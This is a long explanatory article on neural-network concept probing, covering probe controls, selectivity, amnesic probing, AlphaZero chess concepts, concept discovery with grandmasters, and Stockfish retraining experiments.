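# Do concept probing results transfer from game-playing and vision networks to language models?

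## What a concept probe measures, and what it could mean for results to transfer

Concept probing tests whether a human concept can be read from the inside of a neural network. A researcher records the numbers a trained network computes on many inputs, then fits a small model, called a probe, that predicts the concept from those numbers. If the probe predicts accurately on new inputs, the concept can be decoded from the network. Researchers have done this for parts of speech in language models, stripes in image classifiers and threats to the queen in chess engines. Much of the evidence comes from games and images, but the practical demand is now for language models, where developers would like to detect deception, for instance, while a model is running. Whether the evidence carries over depends on what a probe measures.

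Probing developed in both vision and language research. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced its "probes" on image classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces the same idea in language processing to 2015 studies of word vectors.

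### Activations, concepts and probes

A neural network computes its output in stages, called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the numbers it produces for a given input are its activations. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, a layer produces 16,384 activations for one chess position. A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces a separate list of activations for every token, so the researcher has to choose what to give the probe. In the open model Llama-3-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a 2026 survey of interpretability methods, describes picking one designated position, such as the last token. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, tried both the last token and the average over all tokens.

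*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) uses "concept" to mean any function of the network's input that a person specifies. The function might return 1 if the side to move has both its bishops and 0 otherwise, or it might return a score on a continuous scale. Because the function depends only on the input, the same concept can be used to probe many networks. A few lines of code can often compute a chess concept, but no such code exists for a concept such as ambition in a text. Abdelwahab and colleagues therefore had another language model label their examples. They refined its instructions until its accuracy passed 90% on at least 360 examples that people had labelled.

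Write x for the input, f_l(x) for the activations at layer l, and g for the probe. A linear probe for a continuous concept is a weighted sum plus a constant:

g(f_l(x)) = w · f_l(x) + b

For a yes/no concept the usual choice is the logistic version, which squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

g(f_l(x)) = σ(w · f_l(x) + b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The researcher fits w and b on labelled examples without changing the network, then scores the probe on held-out examples. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations. Researchers who study image classifiers call this direction a concept activation vector (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023, *From Neural Activations to Concepts*).

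Suppose a toy network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, where x₁ is 1 if White has a queen, x₂ is 1 if Black has one, and each is 0 otherwise. The concept is "exactly one side has a queen". The network's only layer has two activations, a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

| x₁ | x₂ | a₁ | a₂ | Concept | Linear probe: a₁ − 2a₂ | Logistic probe: σ(4a₁ − 8a₂ − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
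| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

Two scores recur in this literature. For continuous predictions it is r², which compares the probe's squared errors with those of a constant guess at the average:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c is the true value of the concept and c̄ is its mean. The linear probe in the table makes no errors, so r² = 1. If it had returned 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, the squared errors would sum to 0.25 and the squared deviations from c̄ would sum to 1, so r² would be 0.75. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC would still be 1 for those weaker predictions, because both positives score higher than both negatives. AUROC measures only ranking, so a perfect value does not guarantee that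 any particular alarm threshold will work.

### Why a layer cannot add information

In the toy case, a linear probe fit directly to x₁ and x₂ can do no better than return 0.5 every time, for an r² of 0, and no weighted sum of the two inputs has an AUROC above 0.5. Yet x₁ and x₂ completely determine the concept, so the layer added no new information about the queens and only put what was already there into a form that a weighted sum can pick up.

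This holds for every network. Let I(z; h) stand for the mutual information between a concept z and some quantity h, meaning the number of bits of uncertainty about z that knowing h removes. Since the network computes f_l(x) from x, the data processing inequality gives

I(z; f_l(x)) ≤ I(z; x)

Layers can't create information about a concept, and they can lose it, though they can also make it easier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes contain more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the danger in time to escape. They found a similar pattern in ResNet-50, an image classifier. A linear probe for the image's class was wrong 99% of the time on the input pixels and 31% of the time at the last block, even though the available information could not have increased between the two.

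A probe measures only how accessible a concept is to that type of probe. McGrath and colleagues describe the probe as a reader with limited computing power.

### What the controls rule out

When a probe is right 88% of the time, its accuracy may come from the network's training, the input, the network's architecture or the probe itself. The standard controls test these explanations one by one.

Training the same probe on the raw input shows how much it can read before the network does any processing. With language models, it is easy to weaken this control by accident. Abdelwahab and colleagues found accuracy near 50% at Llama-3-8B's embedding layer, which comes before any processing, and well above that in later layers. But at the embedding layer the probe received only the final token of each text, so the result, which they had expected, doesn't show how well a probe would do with simple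 access to all the words.

Probing an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights shows how well a probe can do without anything learned in training. Alain and Bengio found that passing images of handwritten digits through untrained layers cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%, because random mixtures of the inputs make some things easier to separate. In language, probes on untrained networks rely mostly on the identity of words. *No Training Required* (2019) found random sentence encoders very competitive with trained ones on tasks that largely depend on spotting certain words. In *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023), probes on a randomly initialised model clearly beat guessing the most frequent answer, again mostly through word identity, but did far worse than probes on the trained model.

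Training a probe on random labels tests the probe and the experimental set-up. If each example gets its own random label, the probe may fit the examples it has seen but should do no better than chance on new ones. A score above chance on new examples suggests a leak, such as duplicates shared between the training and test sets.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, noticed that this leaves a gap. Words recur, so a probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and be right about every later "dog", without finding anything the network worked out about grammar. Their control task gives each distinct word, not each example, a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs. Only memorising can solve that task. They define

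selectivity = accuracy on the concept − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% and its control 71.2%, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A small neural network used as the probe scored 97.3% and its control 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the neural network could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorization. The choice of measure can also reverse a conclusion about the network being probed. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% to 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 to 26.0).

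Selectivity remains a standard baseline, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as one. To use it, researchers have to guess what the probe might be memorising. Belinkov points out that the original version suits properties of single words and that its extension to whole sentences is unclear. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had to adapt it for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict which internal states from a written chain of reasoning will work when copied into another run. Earlier states work more often than later ones, so a probe could simply memorise a state's position in the chain. To test for this, one of the paper's controls shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat that control by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama and 0.263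 on Qwen.

Low selectivity does not always discredit a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. It scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the other tests indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the control task's assumption that the network cannot help a probe predict random labels.

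### Decodable, represented, used

People writing about probes often conflate three claims. A concept is *decodable* if some probe predicts it on unseen inputs better than the controls do. The network *represents* the concept if the activations carry the concept itself and not a confounder, which is a feature that tends to occur with it. The network *uses* the concept if removing or changing it inside the network would change the output.

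A good probe score shows only that a concept can be decoded from the network. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that reads grammatical category from a language model with 85% accuracy, but may be detecting which word is present and inferring the category from that. Testing on held-out data does not rule this out if the confounder occurs there too. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this problem for their own chess probes, and add that it is a tricky philosophical question what it takes for a network to be "really" computing a concept. In practice, researchers look for inputs where a probe tracking the concept would give a different output from one tracking the confounder.

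A probe can decode a concept from the toy network even if the concept doesn't affect the network's output. Suppose that output depends only on a₁. In the position with both queens, changing a₂ from 1 to 0 then raises the logistic probe's output from 0.12 to almost 1 but leaves the network's output unchanged.

Trained networks behave like this too. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these encoders 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the same design trained on an equally large ordinary sample and 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. With random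 vectors, an encoder of the same design trained on the full data gave only 61.4%. The experiment is hard to repeat on a large language model because it is hard to name a concept that predicting text never requires.

Work on newer models points to the same conclusion. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a language model's activations into many features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. It then ranks the features twice, by how much a probe relies on them and by how strongly they affect the model's true-or-false answer. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer far more often than deleting the same number that ranked high only on the probe's list. The probe therefore relied on some features that drive the answer and some that do not, and its accuracy does not show which are which.

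### The dispute over simple and complex probes

Using a probe to measure accessibility requires choosing how capable the probe may be. The argument for simple probes is that a powerful one can compute the concept itself. At the extreme, a chess engine attached to the raw board would decode nearly every chess concept but reveal nothing about the network being studied. Hewitt and Liang point out more generally that if the activations lose no information about the input, an expressive enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

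Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject this. They take the aim of probing to be an estimate of mutual information, and for any probe g

I(z; h) ≥ H(z) − H_g(z | h)

where H(z) is the uncertainty about the concept beforehand and H_g(z | h) is the probe's average error in bits (its cross-entropy). Every probe gives a lower bound, a better probe gives a tighter one, and so one should use the best probe available however complex it is. Whether the probe "found" the structure or "learned the task" is on this view a false choice.

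The mathematics is sound, but the argument applies too broadly. Pimentel and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that the activations of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself, and they question whether probing is well-founded at all. Finding out what the network has done with its input requires a different quantity, and they call for a formal definition of how easy a property is to extract.

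A more practical argument for non-linear probes is that networks may store some concepts in a form that no weighted sum can read. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) found that linear probes generally performed slightly worse than small neural networks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones in several languages. A linear probe's failure is therefore poor evidence that a concept is absent from the network.

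One option is to score accuracy and complexity together. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs more fitting produces a longer message. The choice of probe also depends on its purpose. A probe used to support a claim about what training made easy to read should be weak. If the goal is a working detector, it hardly matters whether the network or the probe does the computing, as long as the detector keeps working on new inputs.

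### Removing the concept

A probe alone cannot establish that a network uses a concept, so a researcher has to intervene on the network. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) delete the concept from the activations and observe how the output changes. They fit a linear probe, then project the activations to remove the direction it relied on. They repeat this with new probes until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label, then put the cleaned activations back into the network. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions, since any damage may hurt performance.

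Applied to BERT, the method distinguished between concepts that ordinary probing could not tell apart. BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy when it could see them. Deleting coarse parts of speech lowered this to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Deleting information about where phrases begin left accuracy unchanged (94.2%), although a probe had decoded phrase beginnings with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. Across six properties, a small sample, probe accuracy was essentially uncorrelated with the damage from removal. The result for phrase beginnings also depends slightly on the set-up. When BERT had to predict hidden words, deleting this information lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, against 0.3 for random directions.

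Removal can also delete too much or too little. To remove grammatical relations between words, the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and giving the correct relations back did not fully restore performance, so it had deleted other information too. In the toy network, removal deletes too little. Deleting the direction (1, −2) leaves the four positions on a line, at 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 1. The two positions with a single queen now lie between the others, so no single threshold separates them, but a curved probe still does. McGrath and colleagues also worry that edited activations may be unlike anything the network normally produces, so that the later layers return nonsense. Changing the input instead is difficult because concepts are entangled. For example, when a queen is pinned to its king, moving it out of danger puts the king in check.

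Despite these problems, intervention can still show that a model uses what a probe finds. Belinkov's review also covers a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects.

### Three things that could transfer

The question of whether probing results transfer from games and images to language models can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

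*Transfer of a finding* means that the same result holds in another network. McGrath and colleagues argue that if human concepts appear even in AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing itself, "it is likely we will find them elsewhere". Networks in earlier studies had learned from human data and might have absorbed human concepts from it. The conclusion is easy to accept for language models, which learn from human writing, but it does not establish which layer holds a given concept, whether a linear probe can read it or whether the model uses it. Belinkov also cautions that a probing experiment supports conclusions about the trained models it examined, not about architectures in general, because models usually differ in their training data too.

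*Transfer of a method* means that the same procedure gives valid answers in the new setting. Methods also transfer from language models to games. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson adapted amnesic probing to the chess engine Stockfish by removing the concept from the training data. They deleted every position containing it, trained a new network, and had the new version play the old one, measuring playing strength instead of word prediction. This requires a network that takes little enough compute to retrain for each concept. They acknowledge that this will not always be possible, and it seldom is for a large language model.

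*Transfer of a trained probe* means that the same fitted weights still work in a new setting. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes on texts of one to three sentences, then ran them unchanged on 32-sentence stories in which the concept appears in only two sentences. In the passage they show from one story, the output of the ambition probe in Llama-3-8B rises above 0.5 as ambition enters the text and falls again afterwards. This is transfer between types of input within a single model. To cover seven models, they reused the labelled texts but fitted new probes for each model, which is a transfer of method.

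A frozen probe trained on AlphaZero cannot be applied directly to Llama-3-8B, because its 16,384 weights would have to multiply 4,096 activations. Even if the lengths matched, separately trained networks do not number their activations in the same way, so weights fitted to one network would pick out an arbitrary direction in the other without a map between them.

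## Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues chose AlphaZero because it could not have learned its concepts from human data. Earlier evidence of human concepts in neural networks came largely from language models and image classifiers, which are trained on human data. Classifiers are also given human concepts directly, as categories. AlphaZero starts self-play with random weights, and its training does not reward human-like moves or interpretable activations.

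### The argument from self-play

In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues took finding human concepts in AlphaZero as a sign that other networks are likely to have them too. In the 2022 journal version, they wrote more cautiously that the result "broadens the range of systems in which we should expect to find" them.

How far this generalises depends on why the concepts appeared. Strong networks might tend towards human concepts whatever their task. Or the overlap with human concepts might come from the task. People learned to value a queen above a pawn because doing so wins chess games, and AlphaZero trains to win under the same rules. If the task explains the overlap, the result implies little about networks with other tasks. Results from AlphaZero alone can't separate these explanations, and results from another board game would not help much. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, by Lovering,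 Forde and colleagues, probed a version of AlphaZero that plays Hex, but Hex also has fixed rules and a winner.

The experiment can therefore refute the claim that human concepts require human data, but it gives much weaker support for expecting any particular concept in a language model. The self-play result is more directly relevant to what a language model learns after training on human text, when it practices by trial and error on problems with checkable answers and may find methods that no person demonstrated.

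AlphaZero beats the best human players when its network is combined with a search through possible continuations, but McGrath and colleagues probed only the network. So their results do not show that a network that is superhuman on its own still represents human concepts.

### The network, the concepts and the probes

The network's input describes the current position, the positions just before it and details such as castling rights, using 8 × 8 × 119 = 7,616 numbers. The main part of the network consists of 20 residual blocks, which add their output to the activations they receive:

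z_(d+1) = z_d + f_d(z_d)

Here z_d stands for the activations at depth d and f_d for the block's own computation. Each block outputs 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in total. Because each block adds to the existing activations, a concept that becomes readable at block 8 can stay readable at block 20 even if no block in between uses it. After the last block, a policy head assigns a probability to each possible move, and a value head predicts the result of the game on a scale from −1 to 1. Over a million training steps, the network learned to predict the moves that the search preferred and the final results of games, while updated copies of it played new games for it to learn from.

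McGrath and colleagues probed for 209 concepts. They took 93 from Stockfish 8, a version of the engine that evaluates a position by adding up terms written by programmers, such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. The 93 include variants of the same idea, because Stockfish computes many terms separately for White and Black and for the middlegame and endgame. McGrath and colleagues wrote the other 116 themselves, including whether the side to move is in check, whether it can capture the opponent's queen, and whether the opponent threatens mate in one move.

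Since software computes every label, the experiment needs no human annotators and can cover hundreds of thousands of positions. But these labels also make some agreement with AlphaZero likely, because Stockfish's total score estimates who is winning and AlphaZero's value head is trained to predict who wins. If both are accurate, they should often agree, even if they compute their answers very differently.

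McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 randomly chosen human games in the ChessBase archive and removed duplicates. They trained each probe for a continuous concept on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. For yes/no concepts, they balanced positive and negative examples, which left the rarest concept with 50,363 training positions. They split the data by position, so one position from a game could be in the training set and another in the test set. But they drew fewer than two positions per game on average, so near-duplicates should have been rare. A larger caveat is that AlphaZero never trained on human games. The probes show what its activations contain for positions that people reach, which may differ from those it reaches in self-play.

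The probes themselves are linear or logistic, with an added penalty on the weights. Fitting one means minimising

average of (g − c)² + λ Σ|w_i|

where g is the probe's prediction, c the true value, and λ the strength of the penalty. The penalty drives most of the 16,384 weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on relatively few activations. McGrath and colleagues fitted a new probe for every concept, at the input and after each of the 20 blocks. That makes 4,389 probes for each saved copy of the network, and they repeated the process for copies from many points in training. They scored continuous concepts by r² and yes/no concepts by accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.

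### When and where the concepts appear

McGrath and colleagues plot the results for each concept as a surface, which they call a what–when–where plot. One horizontal axis shows training steps and the other shows depth in the network. The height shows the probe's score on the test positions.

Two edges of this surface serve as controls. At depth 0 the probe reads the raw input, and at training step 0 it reads a network with random weights. If both edges are low and the surface rises away from them, training has made the concept easier to read. If the surface is already high at depth 0, the probe can read the concept without the network's help. A count of pawns, for example, is a weighted sum of the numbers that encode the board. As another control, McGrath and colleagues trained probes on random labels, and these scored zero everywhere.

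For Stockfish's total score, the best probes reached an r² above 0.75, so their squared error was less than a quarter of what a constant guess would give. For many concepts, scores stayed low throughout the network until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rose quickly over the early blocks and levelled off, typically by block 10. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network does the computation relevant to these concepts in its first half. The later blocks either choose moves or compute features that their list of concepts does not cover.

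Some concepts did not follow this pattern. Probes for mate threats kept improving with depth, which suggests that later blocks still compute the opponent's possible next moves. Stockfish's threats term became easier to predict as AlphaZero trained, then harder, and it was also harder to predict from later layers. Material imbalance, Stockfish's adjustment for combinations of pieces such as a pair of bishops, could be decoded from early layers but not after the final block. Several pawn concepts could barely be decoded.

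A fading score has more than one explanation. The network may have discarded the information, or kept it in a form that a sparse linear probe cannot read. To see how the concepts relate to the network's output, McGrath and colleagues left the activations aside and predicted the value head's output directly from concept scores:

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

Here c is a list of six Stockfish terms, and tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. Imbalance received almost no weight in the trained network, which fits its absence from the last block. Material and space were the first terms whose weights clearly differed from zero, after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps and gained most of their weight from 32,000 onwards. In a simpler version that used only differences in piece counts, the weights settled after about 128,000 steps near the values chess players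 give the pieces.

This regression measures only correlation, so it cannot show that the network uses any of these terms. Later experiments on chess networks tested whether a concept's probe accuracy correlates with its importance for play.

Some of what AlphaZero learned differed between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two replies that many experts consider equally good. Four separately trained networks gave one of them, the Berlin defence, probabilities of 5.5%, 92.8%, 88.9% and 7.7%. The networks had the same architecture and learned under the same rules, differing only in their random initial weights and the games that followed. A result from one run may therefore not hold for another run of AlphaZero, let alone for a different kind of network.

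### Twelve positions with a queen to capture

McGrath and colleagues examined the largest errors of their most accurate probe for Stockfish's total score, which read block 10 after a million training steps. These were the top 0.05% by squared error, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of them, the probe's score favoured White more than Stockfish's did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange.

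Suppose Black's queen has just captured White's queen and White can recapture. White is a queen behind, worth about nine pawns, but recapturing makes the material level again. It is safe for Stockfish's evaluation function to count only the pieces on the board, because other code in the engine continues the search until exchanges are over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange and use the network to evaluate the position, so a network that ignored the recapture would be badly wrong. If the probe's output is "about level" where Stockfish's function gives "White is losing", the probe may therefore have picked up something AlphaZero got right. McGrath and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis, and they report that this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried.

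These 12 positions could also stand out even if the network did not look ahead at all. Imperfect linear probes tend to underestimate extreme values, so their largest errors should fall on positions with extreme scores. In games between people, a position where one side is down a queen is often in the middle of an exchange, because a player who simply loses a queen usually resigns. Comparing the 12 positions with ones where White is equally far behind but cannot capture the queen would help separate the two explanations.

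Either way, the example shows a problem with using r² to measure how well a network understands a concept. The r² drops whenever the network disagrees with the engine, even when the network is right.

### Limits of the probes and the labels

The penalty that keeps the probes simple can also hide concepts. The network computes 256 numbers for every square, so it might mark a weak pawn in the numbers for the square that pawn occupies. A probe that detects weak pawns anywhere on the board would then need weights on many squares, which the penalty discourages. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that sparse probes can miss features spread across the board. This may explain some of the low scores on pawn concepts. If so, those scores are poor evidence that AlphaZero doesn't represent pawn structure.

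Some labels also depend on judgement. Whether a king is in check is a fact, but Stockfish's programmers had to decide which attacks count as threats and how much each is worth. When AlphaZero's activations predict the threats term less well late in training, the probe's score can't distinguish between two explanations: AlphaZero may represent threats less closely, or it may now evaluate them differently from Stockfish 8.

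Because confounders remain possible and edited activations are hard to trust, McGrath and colleagues claim only a correlation between activations and concepts.

One reader who shared the paper online worried that the hand-coded labels McGrath and colleagues used would be hard to extend to fuzzier domains, where people mostly use language models. When annotators supply the labels instead, their errors look the same as the probe's, and there are no game rules to settle which was wrong.

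### Does AlphaZero learn by concepts?

When the preprint appeared, one reader objected online that decodable concepts do not show that AlphaZero learns by acquiring concepts. The reader argued that if it did, its success on particular kinds of chess puzzle should jump as it acquired each concept, much as a beginner improves after learning to control the centre. The reader saw no such jumps in the plots. In the same discussion, one of the paper's authors wrote that the paper does little interpretation of AlphaZero and mainly studies whether interpreting such a network should be possible in principle.

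That reply gives up the stronger claim, and the paper's evidence on the point is only suggestive. McGrath and colleagues played copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training against each other. The copy from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the copy from 16,000 steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, studied the games before seeing the other results and thought the main difference was that the later copy evaluated the pieces' worth much more accurately. Standard opening moves also became dominant between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps. AlphaZero therefore improved rapidly at roughly the time many concepts became decodable, but because they became decodable together, the timing cannot show that any one of them caused the improvement. Answering the objection would require testing copies from throughout training on a separate set of puzzles for each concept.

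### Extracting concepts without human labels

Probing for a list of human concepts can only find what people already know to look for. In the AlphaZero study, most of these concepts stopped becoming easier to read from the activations halfway through the network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the later layers for concepts that nobody had labelled. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task, and look for each one as a direction in activation space.

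In place of labels, they used AlphaZero's search. From a given position the search considers many continuations, prefers one and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept explains the preference. For each pair of continuations they look for the vector v with the smallest total weight, Σ|v_i|, such that

v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t at every step t

where z⁺_t are the activations t moves into the preferred continuation and z⁻_t are those for the rejected one. They reverse the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something. A vector of zeros satisfies the inequality trivially, so in practice the method also needs some way to exclude it, such as requiring a minimum gap.

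Suppose a layer has two activations, which are (2, 2) and then (3, 1) along the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (1, 2) along the rejected line. The first activation is higher in the preferred line at both steps, so a vector with weight only on that activation meets the condition. A vector with weight only on the second activation fails, because that activation is higher in the preferred line at the first step but lower at the next.

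Schut and colleagues ran the search on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favours concepts that AlphaZero learned late. They then applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

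The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each vector from the main directions of activation in AlphaZero's own games, and again from those in grandmasters' games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100 of the original candidates.

In the student test, students trained on positions chosen for a concept improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also improved more on random test positions, so the chosen positions may have been better chess lessons in general, as well as lessons in one concept.

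An earlier version of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), tested the method on labelled concepts. Near the end of the network's main part, the vectors satisfied their conditions on 99% of held-out tests for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's terms. As few as ten examples were often enough for the pieces, which would help where labels are scarce.

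They also made the kind of intervention that McGrath and colleagues had been wary of, and pushed the activations a small distance towards a concept:

z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖ / ‖v‖)v

Here α and β set the size of the change. With this change, AlphaZero solved more of the puzzles that required the concept, and vectors that had scored better on held-out data helped more. If any small disturbance had the same effect, the quality of the vector should not matter, so the result is some evidence that these directions affect the choice of move. An ordinary probe score cannot provide such evidence.

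### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Concepts that no person has named cannot be checked against human labels, so Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn them. The participants were the grandmasters Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first attempted about four puzzles per concept without help, then studied the same puzzles along with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

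| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Of the 13 concepts, performance improved on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. Because the changes varied so much between concepts, a standard error calculated across the 13 concepts is 0.3 or more, which would still leave the average above zero, but by far fewer standard errors.

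One grandmaster seems to have learned a concept, solving none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one of these puzzles, the grandmaster played a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop from g5, provoking a pawn move, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king enough for White to give up a queen later and still stand better. Without it, the same sacrifice loses. With another concept, which involved giving up material for space, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards.

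The study had no comparison group that spent the same time on unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, although they think players at this level already search for such moves. The puzzles may also have varied in difficulty between phases. The researchers present the study as a proof of concept, and they find it hard to say what the puzzles for a single concept have in common.

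The approach does not need human labels, but it does need three things that chess supplies: a search that ranks alternative continuations, an earlier copy of the network to teach, and a reliable way to tell good moves from bad ones. Schut and colleagues suggest that the method could serve as a framework for other systems, but they did not try it on any.

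## Three tests of what probes show in later chess networks

The AlphaZero study showed which concepts a probe can decode, but not whether the network uses them. Researchers have since tested probe results from other chess networks more rigorously by removing a concept from a network's training, moving the pieces to unfamiliar starting squares, and editing activations to see whether the network chose a different move.

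### Retraining Stockfish without a concept

Recent versions of Stockfish can evaluate positions with a small neural network, NNUE, instead of the hand-written formula that supplied many of the AlphaZero labels. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) probed NNUE for the terms of that formula, at the input and after the first hidden layer. Every term was easier to decode after the layer, but the size of the gain varied. The probe's score more than quadrupled for "winnable", which adjusts the score in endgames that are hard to win, and barely rose for "space". The gains must come either from the clipping of values after the layer's weighted sums, or from the probe learning more easily from its 100,000 positions in the new form, because a linear probe on the input could compute the sums themselves.

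King safety, as the formula defines it, was hard to decode from NNUE, but the network had apparently learned a better measure of it. When Pálsson and Björnsson inspected positions where the formula and the network disagreed about which side was clearly better, the formula often overestimated the danger from a rook or queen, and the network's evaluation was more realistic.

In their later retraining experiment, Pálsson and Björnsson removed six concepts from the training data, one at a time. Each removal took out less than 14% of the positions, and each retrained network played 9,000 games against a network trained on all the data. The table gives the loss in Elo points, the usual rating scale for chess. A player rated 31.6 points below its opponent scores about 45.5% against it.

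| Concept removed from training | Score against the full network | Elo loss |
|---|---|---|
| Queen advantage (only one side has a queen) | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Bishop pair (only one side has both bishops) | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Rook pair | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Knight pair | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Opposite-coloured bishops (one each, on different colours) | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five pawns on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

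The order largely matches what chess books teach. Pálsson and Björnsson made up the dark-square concept expecting it to be irrelevant, and its loss is indistinguishable from zero. Retraining also changed the network's evaluations in ways that fit the missing concept. Without queen advantage, its value for a queen was about half a pawn lower, and without the bishop pair, its value for the second bishop was too low.

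The error margins account for luck in the games but not for differences between training runs. The table has only one retrained network per concept, so a second run could change the order of the smaller losses. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that deleting positions also removes whatever else tends to occur in them.

### How well accuracy predicts importance

They then probed the second layer of the full network on a million positions from online games, using a linear probe, a set of decision trees and a small neural network. Accuracy was highest for queen advantage and lowest for the dark-square pawns. It was nearly identical for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although removing the bishop pair lowered the Elo rating by more than twice as much. A network that tracks material has to count both bishops and knights, so probes may detect both pairs easily even if only one deserves a bonus.

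The next table shows how strongly three measures correlate with the Elo loss across the six concepts.

| Measure | Linear | Decision trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the full network | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy minus accuracy on an untrained network | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy minus accuracy on the network retrained without the concept | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

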